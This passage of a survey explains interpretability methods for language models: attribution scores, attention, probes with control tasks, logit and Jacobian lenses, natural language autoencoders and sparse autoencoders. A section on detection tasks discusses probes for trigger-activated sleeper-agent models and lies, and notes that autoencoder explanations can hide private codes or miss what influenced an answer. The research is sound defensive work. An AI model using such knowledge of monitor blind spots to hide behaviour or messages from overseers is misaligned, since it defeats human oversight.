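where n is the number of words, S runs over all sets of words that leave out word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. A prompt of 20 words has about a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

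Local linear surrogates, of which LIME is the best known, fit a small regression to the large model's behaviour around one input. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, set out the steps for language models:

1. Delete a random selection of words or sentences from the prompt, and set vᵢ to 1 if part i remains and to 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run the model and record f(v), the probability of the original answer.
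3. After many such runs, find the weights w for which the sum of wᵢvᵢ comes closest to f(v). The weight wᵢ is the score of part i.

LIME also gives more influence to versions close to the original input. If we fit a regression with an intercept to the four possible inputs of OR, weighting them equally, we get 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. At (1, 1) this gives 1.25 instead of 1. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists as a general weakness of LIME that its scores need not add up to the model's output.

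| Method | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 1) | What stands for a missing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | a deletion or replacement |
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | nothing, since no word goes missing |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | a baseline vector |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | deletions or replacements in every combination |
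| Linear surrogate | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | deletions or replacements in random combinations |

Setting a variable to 0 is easy, but removing a word is harder. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "film" leaves "the was not good", which is unlike most text the model has seen, so the broken grammar may cause part of any change in the output. Replacing "film" with "book" avoids that problem but measures the difference between the two words instead of the effect of including "film". Palikhe and colleagues list the choice of removal method as one of the unsolved difficulties in applying Shapley values to language models.

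Additive scores also don't match how attention works. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues consider inputs that repeat one word, such as "great" and "great great". An additive model that gives "great" a weight of 2 would output 2 for one occurrence, 4 for two and 6 for three. A one-layer transformer without position information gives the same output however often the word occurs, because attention averages identical vectors. They prove that no such transformer can represent an additive model of its tokens, except in trivial cases. In their experiments, the mismatch persisted in practical models with position information. They instead give each token two scores, one for its effect when it appears alone and one for how much it counts among other tokens.

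The theorem does not rule out useful additive scores for a single prompt. A linear surrogate only has to fit versions of that prompt with parts removed, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that it often predicts the effects of these removals well.

### Attention as an explanation

Attention weights can be misleading as attributions, even though they are positive, sum to 1 and require no extra computation. A head multiplies each weight by a value, so a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. In later layers, the vector at a token's position also contains information from other tokens, so a head that attends to the position of "film" may be using information from elsewhere in the text.

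Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that people should not treat attention weights as explanations. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effects of leaving words out, although those two measures agreed well with each other. They also found that very different weights could produce nearly the same predictions from the same trained model. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first finding but challenged the second, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

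They ran four tests of their own, using F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1:

- They fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this barely mattered (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942), so attention there had little to explain.
- They retrained the model from eight random seeds to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable on film review sentences but varied a lot for some diabetes records.
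- They gave the attention weights to a simpler network that looks at each word separately. On the diabetes data it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently.
- They trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention. This worked, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

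The third test suggests that trained attention picks out useful words. The fourth confirms that other attention patterns can also produce the predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone looking for one true explanation. Their models were LSTMs, an older kind of network, with a single attention layer. K2-Horizon's 32B model has 4,096 attention heads, so there is also the problem of how to combine them.

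Averaging attention across heads works badly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learned a coefficient for each head by deleting parts of many training prompts and measuring the effects. To score a sentence in a new prompt, they multiply each head's attention to the sentence by that head's coefficient and add the results. These scores predicted the effects of deletions about as well as methods that perform many deletions for every prompt. In one example, where a model answers a question about a football player's shortest field goal, one head attends to the three distances that the answer mentions, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image.

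Other recent evidence counts against using raw attention to judge which inputs mattered. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied cases where a model is told not to use a certain word. Average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied, so attention did not distinguish failures from successes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised the attention these tokens received by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and may have got worse in a 3-billion-parameter one. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did help, however, so the tokens themselves matter.

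The LLaMA results come from only two seeds per model, and Dangal and Shakya verified the increase in attention only over short distances. They changed every head in the same way, so their experiment is compatible with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that some heads are informative.

### Tests with randomized weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a minimum requirement for attribution methods: the explanation should change if random numbers replace the model's learned weights. For f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights always give a new explanation. Adebayo and colleagues randomized image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. Gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave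 almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The signs of IG's scores soon became unrelated to the original ones, but people could still make out a bird in the heat map. IG multiplies by the input, so the input's shape can appear in the map regardless of what the model has learned. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, and the IG maps again showed the input's shape.

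Later work made these tests harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and the method passed. Results also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps for an image transformer before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their top tenths was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the tests are necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

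*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended this work to text classifiers. For models that generate text, researchers often use deletion tests instead. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes high-scoring sentences from prompts to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and measures how far the probability of the original output falls. Its graph-based method performed better in all 40 comparisons on two datasets and in another 40 on maths problems. Such tests measure how well scores predict the effects of deletions, and a reasonable attribution can do poorly on them. If a prompt states a deadline twice and each mention gets half the credit, deleting one may have no effect.

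### What attribution cannot guarantee

People often use attributions to infer what a model would do if the input were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that IG, Shapley values and similar methods can do no better at this than random guessing. The argument has five premises:

1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output.
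2. The method is linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
3. The model can be any member of a fairly rich class, in which functions may behave one way near the input and another way farther off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
4. The question is about behaviour near the input, while the baseline is farther away.
5. The person answering sees only the scores.

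An example with one input shows why the scores are not enough. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But near x = 1, increasing x raises f and lowers g, and the score doesn't show which function produced it. If a model's output is a sum of such functions, one for each input, IG and Shapley values assign each input the change in its own function, so the same ambiguity affects every input.

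The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on trained transformers. It also doesn't rule out several uses. In a linear model, the contributions determine the effect of any change. For comparing two particular inputs, such as two patients, a complete method gives a correct total, although the way it divides that total can still hide interactions. The gradient is not complete, but it correctly gives the effect of very small changes, with a value of 1 for f and −1 for g.

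A user with access to the model can also drop the fifth premise and try the change. The lawyer can find out whether an answer depends on a sentence in a contract by deleting the sentence and running the model again. When the contract has a thousand sentences, which could be deleted in many combinations, attribution scores can suggest which deletions to try first.

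## Decodability: what information is present inside

An attribution connects a model's output to its inputs but leaves out the steps in between. In the blood pressure formula, those steps are only terms such as 0.5 × age, whose meaning is obvious. But K2-Horizon's 32B model produces a vector of 5,120 unlabelled numbers at every token position in each of its 64 layers. These numbers, called activations, might contain information about the topic of a text, the user's native language or whether an answer is a lie. A property is decodable if researchers can predict it from the activations on new examples.

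### Reading a complex model with a simple one

The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. To find out whether the residual stream contains information about whether a film review is favourable, we could take these steps:

1. Run the model on 2,000 reviews and save the vector h at the last token of each review after layer 30.
2. Label each review as favourable (1) or unfavourable (0).
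3. Fit a logistic regression to 1,500 of the labelled vectors, with one weight for each of the 5,120 entries. The transformer's own parameters stay fixed.
4. Measure how well the regression classifies the other 500 reviews.

The last step is essential, because a regression with 5,120 weights can almost always fit 1,500 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Some probes are larger. One in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage by language models, is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once.

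A linear probe is a simple model, and its weights can mislead in the same way as the heartbeat sensor's weight of −1. An entry of h with a large weight may contain nothing about the review's verdict, although the probe's accuracy is still valid. A better way to locate the information is to subtract the average activation of unfavourable reviews from that of favourable ones. Each entry of the difference is proportional to the covariance between that entry of h and the label.

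### Present, easy to extract, or used

People may take a probe with 95% accuracy as evidence that the information is present, that it is easy to extract, or that the network uses it. Presence is the weakest of these claims, because a fixed network can't add information about a text beyond what the text already contains. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A large probe that recognises favourable reviews may therefore have learned to judge reviews itself.

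A network can make information easier to extract. Suppose an activation contains two yes-or-no values, x₁ and x₂, and a probe must tell whether exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum with a threshold can do this for all four combinations, so a linear probe fails even though the information is present. If the next layer adds a third entry, x₃ = x₁ AND x₂, a linear probe can compute the answer as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, because their success depends more on what the network has already computed. But a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

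Finding that information is present and easy to extract does not show that the network uses it. The network may have computed x₃ for some other purpose, and later layers may ignore the combination that the probe reads.

### Control tasks

To find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang gave probes a second task with meaningless labels. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same in every sentence. "Run" might always be number 17. A probe can only do well on this task by recognising the word and memorising its number. They defined

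selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it is also far better at memorising random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, did not consistently improve selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to access there.

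Selectivity depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on a similar control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels keep the activations from helping the probe. If activations clearly indicate which word is present, any probe can more easily look up that word's random label.

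A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, so they were detecting more than position. On average, their AUC was about 0.26 higher than the controls' in the Qwen 2.5 model and about 0.28 higher in the LLaMA 3.1 model.

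### Removing the information

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses what a probe finds. It removes the information from the activations, lets the network continue and measures the change in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the formula for a yes-or-no property. If w is the vector of probe weights,

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

where h · w is the probe's weighted sum and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The new activation h̃ has a weighted sum of zero for every input, so this probe can no longer tell the inputs apart.

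The two sensors from the suppressor example show why removing one direction may not be enough to erase a signal. Their readings form a tiny activation, h = (s + n, n), with brain signal s = 3 and heartbeat n = 5. The best probe for s has the weights (1, −1). Removing that direction turns (8, 5) into (6.5, 6.5), and in general both entries become n + s/2. If s and n vary equally, a new probe can still explain a fifth of the variance in s. Researchers therefore repeatedly fit a new probe and remove its direction. Here the second removal leaves (0, 0), which erases the heartbeat too. If the network's behaviour then changed, we wouldn't know whether losing the signal or losing the heartbeat had caused it. Removing the direction given by each entry's covariance with s, (1, 0), would have left (0, 5), erasing the signal but keeping the heartbeat.

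Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour after a clean removal doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because a second copy may exist elsewhere. Researchers can also test what the information does by copying activations between runs, a method called activation patching.

### Turning activations into words

A probe can only find a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. The logit lens needs no labels. It takes the matrix that converts a transformer's final vector into a score for each token and applies it to the vector at an earlier layer:

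scores = W_U h

The logit lens's highest-scoring tokens at a given layer are roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. This works fairly well in late layers, where the hidden state h is already close to the final vector. Earlier layers may represent the same information along different directions, and the lens then returns meaningless tokens. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map for each layer to match the model's final prediction, so it often gives the final answer early and misses the intermediate steps.

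The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derives its map from the effects of activations on the output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each entry of the final vector changes when one entry at layer ℓ changes slightly. The researchers computed Jacobians on 1,000 prompts and averaged them over all prompts, all starting positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards:

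J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged. For a model with 5,120 entries per vector, J_ℓ has about 26 million entries. The lens that uses J_ℓ gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, so it works like a large set of linear probes whose weights come from the network's derivatives instead of labels.

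Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, but it can also hide real ones. If an entry has a derivative of 2 in half of the contexts and −2 in the other half, the average is 0, and the lens misses an entry that matters in every context.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token midway through the copied sentence, the lens returned "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. To test whether such readings have a causal role, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped that item's direction with another's before the model answered. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

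They also divided activation vectors for whole concepts into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, which made up about 93% of the variance, worked in only 5%. The lens therefore finds information that the model can put into words, which is a small part of the activation. For example, when a model had to continue a passage with an adjective, it correctly did so, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model had to name the part of speech.

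The lens also returns only single tokens, so it can miss concepts that need several. According to Barez and colleagues, it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. It may work less well on other models. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. In the first of these layers, it ranked the correct answer below 11,000 other tokens. Fitting the lens on 30 sequences and on 150 gave almost the same result. Both are far fewer than Anthropic's 1,000, but *U-Space* (2026) notes that the reference implementation suggests only about 100. GPT-2 is much smaller than the Claude models, and finding the final answer is not the lens's main purpose, so the result mostly limits how far the Anthropic findings generalise.

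Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. They found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. They therefore group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster and combine these with learned weights:

J_ℓ = a₁J₁ + a₂J₂ + … + aₖJₖ

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also changes how the derivatives pass backwards through the network and filters out spurious tokens, but it is still one linear map per layer. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though they present the work as preliminary. As *a review of anthropic s global workspace paper* points out, such a lens can identify the variables in a computation but reveals little about how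 the network computes them.

### Descriptions in prose

Other methods train a language model to describe activations in sentences. Activation oracles learn to answer questions about them, using examples where the answer is known from the original text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Both start by training on summaries that Claude wrote. After that, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for texts that allow a good reconstruction. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

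FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Training on summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The texts are fluent but often partly invented. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA produced the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were correct more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

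Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such inventions. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a relabelling argument. Suppose the verbalizer writes "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the reconstructor reverses the swap. The reconstructions are as good as before, but a human reader is now wrong about both animals. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one NLA on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

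Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims by replacing them one at a time with false alternatives. The reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases where a topic was known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the text did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking the text's content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the general topic.

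In small synthetic models where every fact was known, Dingeto also found private codes in all five standard training runs. The reconstructor relied on false wording that an independently trained reconstructor couldn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs, where translating the texts into French lowered the FVE only slightly, but the absence of codes doesn't mean a text is true.

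The researchers recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to check them. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in it that paired English translations of foreign prompts with replies in the original language. Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for this.

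### Probes on detection tasks

Linear probes often do very well when researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger such as a particular year appears in the prompt. The detector was the difference between average activations for pairs of answers such as "yes" and "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" It distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Activations for the two kinds of prompt were so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them, so the high score doesn't show that this direction represents danger.

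Probes for deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999, according to Denamganaï's review. They also responded to some honest texts about deception, and the lies in the test data were visible in the transcripts. A later comparison of detectors across seven kinds of lie found that they failed most on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal, where looking inside the model would be most useful.

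Denamganaï's own experiment concerns a fact that the transcript doesn't settle: whether a hint caused a model's answer. The prompts were multiple-choice questions preceded by a hint, for instance that a professor favours option C. Running the model without the hint showed whether it would have chosen C anyway. A linear probe on one activation distinguished answers that the hint had changed from answers that it hadn't:

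| Model | AUC on MMLU (general knowledge) | AUC on WMDP (hazardous knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.76 |

A probe could get some of this right by detecting whether the hinted option was correct. That shortcut doesn't work on MMLU questions where every hint was wrong, and the Qwen probe still scored 0.84 on those, though with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.96. None of the 465 NLA texts for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Replacing them with the output of the logit lens or an activation oracle hardly helped.

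The comparison favours the probe. It was trained on labelled examples of this exact question, while the NLA and the oracle received only a general request to describe the activation. Denamganaï also chose the token position where the probe worked best on Qwen. The result shows that the information was in the activation but missing from the descriptions, though an oracle asked directly about the hint might have done better.

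*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found a similar gap in models trained to keep a secret word. Some fine-tuned oracles could not report certain words, but linear probes on the models' activations could still tell the models apart, even in conversations on unrelated topics.

Probes also take much less compute than NLAs. A linear probe on K2-Horizon's 32B model needs 5,120 multiplications per activation, whereas an NLA must generate about 500 tokens with a full language model. But a probe can stop working if developers keep training the model. In Dingeto's experiments, the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, and a linear map from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes' accuracy without new labels.

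## What the parts of a high-dimensional network represent

Researchers who use a probe choose a property and then look for it in the activations. They can also start with the network's parts and ask what each one represents. A coefficient in the blood pressure formula has a meaning because it multiplies a named input. A transformer has several kinds of parts, including single weights, entries of the residual stream and neurons, and some of them have no meaning on their own.

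### Arbitrary axes and privileged axes

Each neuron in K2-Horizon's 32B model multiplies the 5,120 entries of the residual stream by its own weights and adds the results. The entries are unlabeled, and we could rotate the stream and the weights together, changing every entry and weight, without changing what the model does. Take a stream with two entries, h = (3, 4), and a neuron with weights (1, 0). The weighted sum is 3. One rotation turns h into (5, 0) and the weights into (0.6, −0.8). The sum is now 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 0, which is still 3.

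The same works for a full model. If R is a rotation and W is a matrix that reads from the stream, then

(W Rᵀ)(R h) = W h

If we also rotate everything the layers write to the stream, every neuron and attention head receives the same numbers as before. The usual rescaling steps don't prevent this, because they divide a vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change, and we can merge any other multipliers into the next matrix. Nearly all of the rotated model's 34.8 billion weights are different, but its outputs are identical. A single weight therefore rarely means anything by itself, and nothing in the architecture makes entry 7 of the stream more special than any other direction.

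Neurons are different, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Suppose two neurons have the weighted sums 1 and −1, and the function is max(0, x), which returns 1 and 0. If we rotate the pair by 45° before applying the function and rotate it back afterwards, we get 1 and −1. Because the rotation changes the result, the neurons' axes are not arbitrary, and researchers call them a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with the axes during training, though they may not.

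Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of axes matters in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of numbers inside Llama 3.1 8B that preserves its choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They needed about 100 times fewer neuron activations than entries from the MLP's output, which is the same activations after a matrix maps them onto the residual stream's arbitrary axes.

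### Neurons with several meanings

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would respond to one visual feature, such as the colour red. Real networks looked much messier. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic.

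By the standards of 2023, most neurons in language models were uninterpretable. Nick Cammarata recalls two results from that year in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

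### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can give them three directions of length 1, separated by 120°:

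d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores features by adding the directions of the active ones. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction, then replaces a negative result with 0. The dot product of any two different feature directions is −0.5.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readings | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
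| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, it outputs half the true value of each, and when all three are active, they cancel and it outputs zero for each. How well this works depends on how often features are active together. If each is active independently with probability p, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and predicting the average for the third gives an error of p(1 − p). Superposition has the smaller error whenever p is below one third, and at p = 1% its error is 65 times smaller.

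Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of problem and saw a similar switch. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that the networks changed abruptly between storing features in superposition and not doing so, and that the directions formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. It also says it is very unclear which of these findings carry over to real networks.

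In a large network with 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.014, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. If 100 other features are active, together they typically shift the reading of any one feature by about 0.14. The network can therefore store far more than 5,120 features, provided only a small number are active at a time.

If the two stored numbers are neurons, superposition makes them polysemantic. The first neuron has the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. Two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are not in superposition, because they don't overlap and there are only two of them in two dimensions, but each neuron responds to both.

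Superposition also mixes up the weights. Let the three directions stand for France, Japan and Peru in a layer's input, and let the same three directions, shifted round by one, stand for Paris, Tokyo and Lima in its output. One way to store the capitals is to multiply each output vector by its input vector, which gives a 2 × 2 table for each country, and add up the three tables:

W = Σ (capital)(country)ᵀ

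This needs four weights. Applied to France, they return 1.5 times the direction for Paris, and they do the same for the other two countries and their capitals. The top-left weight is −0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.75, with one term from each fact, so it doesn't store any single fact.

This kind of storage is called a Hebbian memory. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the MLP layers of transformers work similarly, and gives a formula for building a fact-storing MLP without training. Storing F facts this way takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate and close to what other researchers had measured in language models. We understand such an MLP completely because people constructed it, even though its individual weights are meaningless. This doesn't show that a trained MLP uses the same construction.

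### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers have to find the directions first. The most common tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activation vectors x from one place in the network.
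2. Choose the size of the dictionary. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used had eight times as many items as the activations had entries.
3. For each x, compute a strength for every item: f = max(0, W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc).
4. Rebuild the activation from the strengths: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one item.
5. Adjust the SAE's weights by gradient descent to make the following sum small:

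loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term of the loss measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second is a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to 0. The hyperparameter λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length so that the SAE can't lower the penalty by using longer vectors with smaller strengths. After training, people or language models label each item by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

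The penalty on total strength can, in principle, separate features that a simple reading confuses. In the triangle, the vector for features 1 and 2 equals d₁ + d₂, with a total strength of 2. Because the three directions sum to zero, it also equals 2d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃, with a total strength of 5, so the penalty favours the correct answer, d₁ + d₂.

Bricken and colleagues applied an SAE to a layer with 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, web requests and Hebrew text, and raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. The method looked like a way around the failure to make sense of MLP layers, which another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread had called a major obstacle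 in 2022.

### Where the dictionaries fall short

An SAE only approximates the activations, partly because its loss penalizes strength. If a single feature is active with a strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is smallest when the SAE assigns it a strength of 0.9, which is too low. Later designs avoid this, for instance by allowing a fixed number of active items instead of penalizing strength. The encoder also introduces error, because it computes only one weighted sum per item before clipping. Even with a perfect dictionary, no such encoder gives the right strengths for all single features and all pairs in the triangle.

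These errors can make a model much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually leaves a language model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers report the increase in loss on a linear scale, which makes the damage look smaller, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. In reply, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda broadly agreed, but thought the conversion to computing power was difficult and said that nobody really knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality. The estimate is two years old and concerns the SAEs of the time.

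The items in a dictionary also depend on its size. A small dictionary may have one item for cars, while a larger one may have separate items for taxis, vans and sports cars. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, we can't use an SAE to determine how many features a network has. Items can also change with the random seed and the training data.

Feature absorption is more misleading. Suppose the activation for "snake" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words that begin with S and one for snakes. If the SAE uses a separate item for each direction, their total strength is 2. If it uses a single item that points halfway between them, it can rebuild the same activation at a strength of only 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours a "snake" item that includes the information about the letter, while the "begins with S" item stays at 0 for this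 word. A researcher who relies on the "begins with S" label would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't register the first letter of "snake".

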